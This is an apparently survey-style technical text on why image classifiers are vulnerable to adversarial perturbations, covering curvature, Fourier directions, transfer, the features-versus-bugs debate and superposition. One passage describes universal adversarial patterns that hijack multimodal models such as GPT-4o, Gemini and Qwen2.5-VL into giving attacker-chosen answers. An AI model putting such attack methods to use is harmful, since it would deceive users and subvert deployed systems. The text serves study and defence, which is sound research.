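On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an l2 length of 2,000 fooled the network on 85% of images, while a random vector of the same length fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. They argued that the best universal perturbation would be about that long too if the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions.

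To compare the orientation of the decision boundaries near different images, they computed the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary from each of many images. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal. They scaled the normals to length one and stacked them as the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how much of the columns' total variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A two-class linear classifier has only one nonzero singular value, because all its normals lie on the same line. CaffeNet's singular values fell faster than those of a matrix with random columns, so a low-dimensional subspace contains most of the normals' variation.

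The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images they had not used to find the subspace, almost four times the rate for ordinary random noise.

A rough calculation shows why the subspace matters so much. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from a 100-dimensional subspace typically has a component of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along any given direction in that subspace. If the vector is drawn from the full space of 150,528 dimensions, the component along a given direction is only about 5. The estimate of 20,000 for random noise implies that a typical image is about 50 from the boundary. If every boundary were flat and every normal lay inside the subspace, the random vector from the subspace would push about 40% of images across. The close match with 38% is partly luck, since distances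 vary between images. The same calculation predicts almost no errors from ordinary noise, but such noise fooled the network on 10% of images.

With flat boundaries and one rival class per image, a random vector can't do much better than this, because it pushes about half of the images away from their boundaries. If there are many classes, an attacker who chooses the direction can do better by raising the logit of one class until it is the highest for almost every image. The perturbations for GoogLeNet worked partly in this way, sending most images to a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm doesn't aim for any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the input space.

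Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) formalized the flat-boundary explanation as a theorem in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary and all the normals lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. Then there is a vector of length $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ that changes the class of at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. For $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the length is 82. But they noted that $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes for deep networks. With $m = 1{,}000$, the length is 261, not much shorter than the roughly 388 that random noise needs in 150,528 dimensions. They concluded that flat boundaries could explain only part of the effect.

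### Why shared curvature produces universal perturbations

Suppose an image is at distance 1 from the boundary, and an attacker moves it at right angles to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat, the image never crosses it. Now suppose that the boundary bends around the image, so that in the plane of these two directions the class occupies a disc of radius $R$, and the image is 1 inside the edge. After a sideways step of length $t$, the image is $\sqrt{(R-1)^2 + t^2}$ from the centre, so it leaves the disc once

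$$t > \sqrt{2R - 1}.$$

For $R = 50$, a step of 10 is enough, in either sideways direction. If the boundary bends this way towards most images along the same direction, one step of length 10 changes the class of all of them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) argues more generally that curvature along a direction limits how far away the boundary can be in that direction, and that directions with shared curvature are therefore universal perturbations.

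The 2017 theorem makes this precise for random directions in a subspace. Let $\kappa$ measure how sharply the boundary bends towards an image, with larger values for smaller discs. The assumptions are:

- Every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, which only fixes the unit of length.
- Near almost every image, the class region lies inside a quadratic surface. This has to hold over the whole length of the perturbation.
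- There is one subspace of $m$ dimensions that works for almost all images. For each image, the surface bends towards it with curvature of at least $\kappa$ along all but a share $\beta$ of the subspace's directions.

Under these assumptions, some vector in the subspace of length

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

changes the class of at least a share $1 - \delta - \beta$ of images. The first term corresponds to the sideways step out of the disc. The second allows for random directions that point partly away from the boundary. With $m = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the length is 6.6 for $\kappa = 0.1$ and 45 for $\kappa = 0.01$, so the theorem guarantees a short perturbation only if the shared curvature is strong.

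The proof draws the vector at random from the curved subspace, so an attacker who knows that subspace should be able to use almost any long enough vector in it. Experiments can test this prediction. The normals don't have to lie in the subspace, and the boundary can be flat in every other direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrasted their result, in which more curvature means more vulnerability, with earlier work that attributed vulnerability to linearity or flat boundaries. But the theorem takes the distance from each image to its nearest boundary as given, so it can explain why one direction works for many images but not why the boundary is so close to each image. The linear and high-dimensional arguments are meant to explain that closeness.

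### Measuring the curvature

The same researchers tested the prediction on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how a surface bends, at the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training images. They averaged the 100 tables and kept the directions with the strongest average curvature towards the images. For validation images, the boundary also bent towards the image along most directions in the subspace spanned by these directions, as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

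Random vectors from the subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, though they were only one-fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. They performed about as well as the 2016 algorithm but required only 100 training images, compared with at least 2,000 for that algorithm. Random vectors from a subspace of boundary normals did clearly worse, which is evidence that a flat model of the decision boundary is incomplete.

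The researchers also looked at universal perturbations that the 2016 algorithm had found without any information about curvature. For both LeNet and CaffeNet, the boundary bent strongly towards images along these perturbations but was almost flat along random directions. The curved subspace also contains many perpendicular vectors, which would explain why retraining VGG-F on ten perturbations helped so little.

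Different networks share much of the subspace. The subspaces of LeNet and NiN, two CIFAR-10 networks, overlapped far more than two random subspaces would. Along a direction that the researchers computed from CaffeNet, VGG-16's decision boundary also curved towards most of the images they showed.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, made more detailed measurements of LeNet and NiN. Near 1,000 validation images, the boundary was almost flat along the great majority of directions. To find curved directions that images share, they collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the leading 200 of the 3,072 dimensions. The boundary was also unusually curved along the first of these at images they had not used. LeNet misclassified many more images with noise added inside this subspace than with equally strong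 noise perpendicular to it.

They then measured how much of various vectors lies in the subspace, as a share of each vector's length:

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Change from slightly shifting the picture | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The 0.25 for noise matches chance, since $\sqrt{200/3072} = 0.255$. DeepFool's perturbations lie in the subspace far more than noise does. But squared lengths add up across orthogonal directions, so the subspace accounts for only $0.64^2$, or 41%, of each perturbation's squared length. Most of the
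 perturbation is still specific to its image or lies in less curved directions.

The low figures for differences between images fit another result from the same paper. On CaffeNet, the straight line between two images with the same predicted label stayed in that label's region about 80% of the time. When it didn't, the researchers could always find a longer path that did. A network's predicted label can therefore stay the same across the large difference between two photographs, yet change after a tiny step in a direction along which the decision boundary is curved.

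Fawzi and colleagues ranked the shared directions by the size of the curvature and ignored its sign. The theorem requires boundaries that bend towards the image, so these measurements support it less than they first appear to. They also found that the curvature near ordinary images is negative on average, which means the boundary bends slightly away from the image. The averaged Hessians from LeNet are better evidence on this point because they keep the sign.

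Curvature has a looser meaning for ReLU networks. Their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces, so the second derivatives are zero except at the joins, and curvature can only describe how quickly the boundary changes direction over some distance. The theorem can still apply, since it requires only that the class region lie inside a curved surface.

The researchers used the negative average curvature to detect attacks. After DeepFool has pushed an image just across the boundary, the image is on the other side of the same surface, so the sign of the average curvature flips. Using the sign alone, they could distinguish original images from perturbed ones more than 90% of the time on LeNet and NiN. Detection became less accurate when they made the perturbations two or five times longer, because the test depends on the shape of the boundary very close to the image.

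### Fourier directions in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks may share weak directions for a simpler reason. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image, so if we ignore the edges, it turns a regular wave of light and dark stripes into another wave of the same frequency and orientation, only stronger or weaker. These waves are the Fourier basis functions, which can be combined to make any image.

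In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) used this fact to extend the linear explanation. They proved that for a stack of convolutional layers without nonlinear units, the input direction that changes the output most is a single wave, with its own strength in each colour channel. This still holds with shortcut connections and normalisation layers, but layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies together. A linear stack amplifies a wave equally whatever image it is added to, so the most amplified wave is a natural candidate for a universal perturbation.

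Real networks have nonlinear units, so the researchers tested the idea directly. They chose one wave that worked well on average across four ImageNet networks and added it to every image, limiting its l-infinity norm to 10/255. For comparison, they used whichever of the published 2016 universal perturbations worked best on each network.

| Network | Random noise | One wave | Best 2016 perturbation |
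|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 56.0% |

A single wave had between two-thirds and four-fifths of the effect of the 2016 perturbations, although it is a much simpler pattern and choosing it requires only the networks' predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, with a separate wave for each network, fooling rates ranged from 50.7 to 82.3%, compared with 5.0 to 8.1% for noise. Changing one pixel by its full range fooled the networks on almost no images, even though that change can have about the same l2 norm.

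Further tests support the idea that the architecture is responsible. Fully connected networks, which don't reuse filters across positions, mostly weren't especially vulnerable to any particular frequency. The 2016 universal perturbations were concentrated at low and middle frequencies, where the ImageNet networks were most sensitive, and FGSM perturbations on smaller datasets followed a similar pattern. One exception was MNIST, where a wave with a budget of 30/255 fooled three of the four convolutional networks on less than 0.5% of digits. Tsuzuku and Sato suspected that networks learn the true signal better on such an easy, uniform dataset.

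Their derivation doesn't involve curvature, so it gives a different explanation of why images share weak directions. But the two explanations may describe some of the same directions. In LeNet, the shared directions along which Fawzi and colleagues found the decision boundary most curved look like small patches of stripes, which are waves confined to one part of the image.

### Directions that transfer between models

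Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, asked when a direction must work on several models as well as several inputs. For linear models, the answer is surprisingly general. Take two classes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ that some linear classifier can separate. The classifier with the widest possible margin between them has weights $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ that gets every training example right by a margin of at least $\gamma$,

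$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i > 0.$$

Moving an input along $w^*$ therefore raises the second classifier's score at a steady rate, and moving it the other way lowers the score. If all the examples of a class are moved far enough in one direction, every linear classifier that separates the training data will misclassify them. Charles and colleagues extended this result to classifiers that make some errors and were trained on separate samples of the same data. The direction then fools the classifiers on a large share of both samples, provided each one classifies most of its own sample correctly and with high confidence.

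For two-layer ReLU networks, the result requires the stronger assumption that no output weight is negative. The region of one class is then convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a straight path from one point stayed inside a convex region forever, a path in the same direction from any other point inside would too (leaving aside cases that only touch the edge). So if a direction leads from one training example out of the region to an example of the other class, moving far enough in that direction takes every input in the region out of it.

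These theorems do not limit how far the input must move. For the ReLU networks, the direction is the difference between two images of different classes, and a full step along it can turn one image into the other. In the LeNet and NiN measurements, differences between images lay mostly outside the sensitive subspace. The theorems therefore show that shared directions exist, but give little evidence about whether short universal perturbations exist.

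The ReLU direction also works on linear classifiers, while the linear direction can fail on the ReLU networks. Charles and colleagues tested for the same asymmetry on MNIST using 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on a random 10,000 digits. They computed perturbations for individual images with an iterative attack and added them to the inputs of the other models. Perturbations from neural networks fooled other networks, and fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did. Perturbations from the linear models fooled the neural networks only slightly more often than noise.

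The linear account of transfer predicts that perturbations for a linear classifier should also work well on neural networks trained for the same task. On these digits they hardly worked, which is some evidence against that account.

### Universal perturbations on recent models

Most of the experiments above used convolutional networks from before 2018. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compare them with one another. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that perturbations designed for convolutional networks have known limitations on transformers. However, attacks designed for transformers still find universal perturbations.

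In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven vision transformers that turn microscope images of tissue into numerical features. A linear classifier on top of each model sorted the images into nine tissue types. The researchers computed one pattern from 900 images and a single model, UNI2-h, with an l-infinity limit of 20/255. On new images, the pattern reduced that model's accuracy to 12.3%, close to the 11.1% that guessing would achieve. It also lowered accuracy on models not used to compute it, from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect.

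The budget is twice that of the 2016 experiments, so the results are not directly comparable, but they do confirm that universality and strength are separate properties. When Wang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, accuracy on those images fell to zero, but applying the same perturbations to other images left accuracy at 95.0%.

The universal patterns often had a visible grid aligned with the edges of the transformer's patches. They seem to reflect how the architecture processes an image, as wave patterns do for convolutional networks. All seven models divide images into patches in a similar way, which may be one reason the attack transferred so well. The researchers instead emphasised that the models seem to represent tissue similarly.

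Universal perturbations also affect multimodal models, which can answer questions about images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes patterns that keep working when the question or task changes. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), Lu, Yu and colleagues attacked commercial models without access to their weights by computing patterns on openly available image encoders. They designed each pattern to make the model describe any image as one chosen target. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, their method beat the best earlier universal attack's success rate on new images by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, both of which are now well behind the leading models.

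A single pattern can even produce different errors for different images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Router*, trained a border six pixels wide that made the open model Qwen2.5-VL give a different chosen answer for each kind of image. It succeeded on 93% of test images when there were two kinds, 66% with five and 31% with nine. The border is plainly visible and the attacker needs the model's weights, so this is a different threat from a faint perturbation. The researchers found that the border moved all the images to a distant region of the models' internal feature space, where the remaining differences between images determined the model's answer.

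## Vulnerable directions as features the network uses

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), Jetley, Lord and Torr argued that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions that they use to classify ordinary images. For example, if adding one pattern pushes almost any photograph towards the label "frog", the network may recognise real frogs partly by measuring how much of that pattern an image contains.

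### Class scores along one direction

Jetley and colleagues started from the theory of shared curvature but looked for directions one class at a time. For the class "frog", the method is:

1. Take the images that the network assigns to other classes, and use DeepFool to push each one to its boundary with "frog".
2. At that point, compute the Hessian of the frog logit minus the logit of the image's original class.
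3. Average the Hessians over all the images, and sort the average's perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) by how sharply they curve.

Moving an image far enough along a positively curved direction should make the network classify it as a frog. Moving an image of a frog along a negatively curved direction should make the network classify it as something else, and moving an image along a flat direction should have no effect. All three predictions held when the researchers moved images along these directions and plotted the logits.

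In one CIFAR-10 network, a strongly curved frog direction looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and adding it to a deer makes the network answer "frog". The plots for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. If $s$ is the amount of the pattern in an image and $x_\perp$ is everything else in the image, the logit is therefore roughly a sum of two separate parts:

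$$f_c(x) \approx G(s) + H(x_\perp).$$

Changing $s$ then has about the same effect on every image, so the direction works as a universal perturbation. Each such direction favours a particular class, which also explains why the universal perturbations of 2016 sent most images to a few dominant labels.

The curves were also roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the stripes worked about as well as adding them. Jetley and colleagues suggested that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because contrast often reverses in nature. A bird, for example, can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. Networks trained on MNIST digits, which always have the same contrast, did not always show the symmetry.

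### Classifying with only the vulnerable directions

If the network classifies along these directions, it should still work when the rest of the image is removed. The researchers tested this by keeping only an image's components along a chosen set of directions. A fairly small number of the directions with the strongest curvature, positive or negative, was often enough for the network to classify nearly as well as before. The flattest directions were much less useful. The subspaces that gave high accuracy also contained a large share of the length of DeepFool, FGSM and universal perturbations.

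Accuracy on training and test images was almost identical when only the most curved directions remained. A gap appeared as the researchers added less sensitive directions. This is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that vulnerability comes from overfitting, at least in the usual sense of learning patterns that fail on new images.

The researchers got similar results with a simpler method, which let them include ImageNet networks. They stacked many DeepFool perturbations in a matrix and took its leading singular vectors. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, describes these vectors as closely aligned with the shared curved directions. However, a subspace chosen only to preserve as much of each image as possible might also support good accuracy, and the comparison with flat directions doesn't rule that out.

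They also ran DeepFool inside each subspace by projecting its gradients onto the subspace before every step. The perturbations it needed were short in subspaces where people could still recognise the projected images, and long in the others. This is partly because the subspaces are ordered so that the leading ones are those DeepFool uses most. But that ordering does not explain why the leading subspaces also contain so much of the images.

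### What happens when a defence removes some directions

Shrinking an image removes fine detail, which also removes some of the directions an attacker can use. Jetley and colleagues computed DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, then shrank 2,000 test images and enlarged them again before classifying them. They multiplied the original perturbations by factors of up to ten.

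| Shrunk to (pixels a side) | Clean accuracy | Fooled, original length | Twice the length | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

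At 100 pixels, the defence cuts the fooling rate from 100% to 41.65% and lowers accuracy by 9.65 points. But DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so almost any disturbance can undo its perturbations. Making them ten times longer in the same direction raises the fooling rate to 88.30%, and they are still only about 1.5% as long as the images. An attacker can do better by recomputing the direction for the network with the resizing step included. Jetley and colleagues found that this attack was as effective as the original was without the defence.

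In the third column, the fooling rate rises slightly as the images get smaller, perhaps because shrinking alone changes some predictions.

### Training on perturbed images with changed labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a more direct way to test whether perturbations contain class information. They defined a feature as any function $f$ of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

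$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose one input value is always 0.5 in one class and $-0.5$ in the other, and a second value is always 0.01 in the first class and $-0.01$ in the other. After scaling, both features have a correlation of 1 with the label. If an attacker can change each value by 0.03, the first correlation falls only to 0.94, while the second falls to $-2$. Ordinary training rewards a network equally for using either feature. In the boundary-tilting example, by contrast, the value that hardly varied carried no information about the class.

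To see whether real networks use features like the second one, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to add a small perturbation that makes the network predict it.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, almost every label now looks wrong.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
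5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose targets either at random or by moving each class to the next one in the list, so every cat, for instance, was labeled "deer". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | On Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
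| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A network that learned from the visible animals would label every cat "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. The network in this row could reach 43.7% accuracy only by learning features from the perturbations that also occur in real deer. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images contain such features too.

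Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why perturbations transfer between networks, arguing that separately trained networks are likely to learn the same predictive patterns. They trained five architectures on next-class data made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this data.

In a companion experiment, researchers tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They adjusted unrelated images until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to them as it did to the original training images. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images had good accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the images instead, the new network had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

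Later tests weakened this second result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the supposedly robust images still contain fragile features.

### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies that the online journal Distill published in August 2019. When the targets are random, the visible object is unrelated to the new label, so even a slight shift in a robust feature can help predict that label. A linear classifier trained on the random-target data with only ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With next-class targets it reached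 only 6.81%, so the objection does not affect this stronger version of the experiment.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also identifies a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. The tilted classifier's score in the earlier example, $u + 10v$, is such a mixture. Only $u$ predicts the class, but lowering both values by 0.1 lowers the score by 1.1 and reverses its sign. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but replied that such mixtures would fail the next-class test. The attack would reverse only $v$, so the new network would learn to link $u$ with the wrong class.

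In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelled with its mistaken answers. A new network trained on those images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, and that the same happens with adversarial images. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that information passes from one network to the next, but argued that this information could help on real images only if it concerned useful features.

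The most important reply was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran designed an attack that fools one network $f$ while ten others, trained the same way from different starting weights, continue to give the right answer. With target class $t$ and true class $y$, each step follows

$$-\Big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f, x, t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_i, x, y)\Big).$$

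He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Trained on the perturbed images: accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
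| Nakkiran's, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool $f$ almost every time, but a network trained on them learns only to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. So some adversarial directions carry no useful feature that another network can learn. Even ordinary PGD gave mixed results, and under the l-infinity budget the new network learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations.

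He also built a task with no fragile features, in which every image is nearly all black ($-1$) or all white ($+1$). A simple linear classifier tolerates changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when 10% of the training labels were wrong and a ResNet-18 learned to fit them, a change of 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test image. After a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

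Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had claimed that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. They argued that removing the bugs from a network would therefore not be enough to make it robust.

### How many perturbations use features

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure what proportion of adversarial perturbations are bugs and what proportion use features. For each successful attack, they gave the original and perturbed images to four other networks that differed from the target only in their random starting weights. They classified the perturbation as a bug if the four networks' average output hardly changed, and as using features if it changed about as much as it does between real images of the two classes.

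On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a large share of successful PGD perturbations were bugs when the perturbation budget was small, but most used features when it was larger. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and attackers needed a budget of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 to alter the features those networks use.

Bugs were also easily disrupted by changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the same kinds they had used in training. Images perturbed with ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. For images perturbed with Nakkiran's method, the network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

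The measure counts whatever transfers between networks as a feature of the data. It could therefore miscount a weakness that networks share because of their architecture, such as the sensitivity of convolutional networks to certain waves.

Even a pattern that predicts labels may be useful only for that purpose. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted fragile features from ordinary classifiers and used them to train models that learn without labels, such as diffusion models, which learn by removing noise from images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a classifier trained with labels on the fragile features alone reached 64.5% of the accuracy it had with natural images, compared with 14.1% for a diffusion model. Li and colleagues therefore called fragile features shortcuts. The diffusion model may also have done worse because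 a model that learns to restore pixels gains little from patterns too faint to change them much.

### Superposition

A network layer with 500 units has 500 dimensions, but it may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others, an arrangement called superposition. This works well on ordinary images because few features are present at once, so the overlaps seldom add up, but an attacker can deliberately perturb an image so that they do.

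Take three features, A, B and C, in a layer with two dimensions:

$$v_A = (1, 0), \qquad v_B = (0, 1), \qquad v_C = (-0.6, 0.8).$$

If an input contains amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the features, the layer holds $h = a v_A + b v_B + c v_C$. The network scores each feature by the inner product of $h$ with its direction:

$$z_A = a - 0.6c, \qquad z_B = b + 0.8c, \qquad z_C = -0.6a + 0.8b + c.$$

Suppose the correct output is the feature present in the largest amount, and the input is $(a, b, c) = (1, 0.7, 0)$. The scores are 1, 0.7 and $-0.04$, so the network correctly outputs A. An attacker then raises $c$ to 0.22 and leaves $a$ and $b$ unchanged. The scores become 0.868, 0.876 and 0.18, so the network outputs B, even though the attacker added only C and the input still contains more of A than of B.

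An attacker who can change each of the three amounts by up to $\varepsilon$ needs only $\varepsilon = 0.09$. If the layer had three dimensions and the directions were perpendicular, the attacker would need $\varepsilon = 0.15$, which would make the amounts of A and B actually equal.

Two layers can pack the same number of features into the same number of dimensions and still differ greatly in vulnerability, because the arrangement of the feature directions also matters. If the three directions are equally spaced, 120 degrees apart, C lowers the scores of A and B equally, and the network always picks the feature present in the largest amount.

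Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this account in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In small linear networks, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features, and PGD found almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Whether attacks transferred between networks also depended on the overlaps. When correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

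Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. From the overlaps between classes in that layer, they predicted how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining eight logits. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. In the same networks without a narrow layer, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it. Their image tests cover only overlaps between classes at the output, so they give little evidence about features in earlier layers.

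### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) made the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They began with a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network represents more features when each one is rarer in the data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared.

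They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with a single gradient step, 10% as long as an average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, which again suggests that the arrangement matters. They then tested the reverse effect by training the networks adversarially, and superposition fell. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

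Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so for ImageNet Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness affects superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few directions from a large dictionary, on ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition.

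Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. (A September 2025 correction fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference.)

Both measurements are indirect. Robust networks may have activity that varies in fewer directions, which is easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activity might also need more entries to describe any unfamiliar input. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures may be incomplete and that they can't say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

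Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy network to test which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and made the other 70, called non-robust, weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity tested, from 78% to 90%. The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

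The result is clean partly because of the design. The attack's budget is roughly 1 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can easily overwhelm it. The network has no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here only means that a feature is faint. Elimadi notes that the setting is far from real classification, and he left out sparsity levels at or below 70% and at or above 98%, where networks drop most features or keep all of them regardless of training.

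### Useful features or directions without data

The view that vulnerable directions are useful features conflicts with the idea, from the dimpled manifold model and Melamed's theorems, that these directions lead away from the data. If ordinary perturbations lay only in directions where images never vary, a network trained on them would learn nothing that helps classify real test images. The 43.7% accuracy in the next-class experiment rules out that extreme version for PGD. Jetley and colleagues' projections are also hard to reconcile with that version, because images reduced to their off-data directions would contain nothing the network could use to classify them.

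Nakkiran's results favour the off-data account for a different set of perturbations. He pictures the gradient as having two parts. One runs along the data and carries features, and the other points away from the data and is largely random. PGD follows both parts, while his attack is designed to follow only the second. Melamed's experiment fits this picture, since using smaller initial weights shrank the random part and made networks more robust.

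The difference in method may explain why Jetley and colleagues saw mainly features. They combined perturbations from many images and kept the leading directions, which preserves what the perturbations have in common. Parts specific to one image, including many bugs, would tend to drop out.

One measurement is hard to reconcile with either view. Fawzi and colleagues found that differences between CIFAR-10 images lie mostly outside the shared curved subspace, with only about 1% of their squared length inside it. The subspace therefore seems to be off the data. But if networks can classify from such directions, as the projections suggest, the small part inside must contain a good deal of information about the class, as one would expect of features that are predictive but faint. This comparison is tentative because the two groups built their subspaces differently.

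Superposition offers a way to combine the two accounts. An attack may activate only features that real images contain and the network uses, but in combinations that don't occur in real images. Stevinson and colleagues expect such perturbations to lie off the data in general.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

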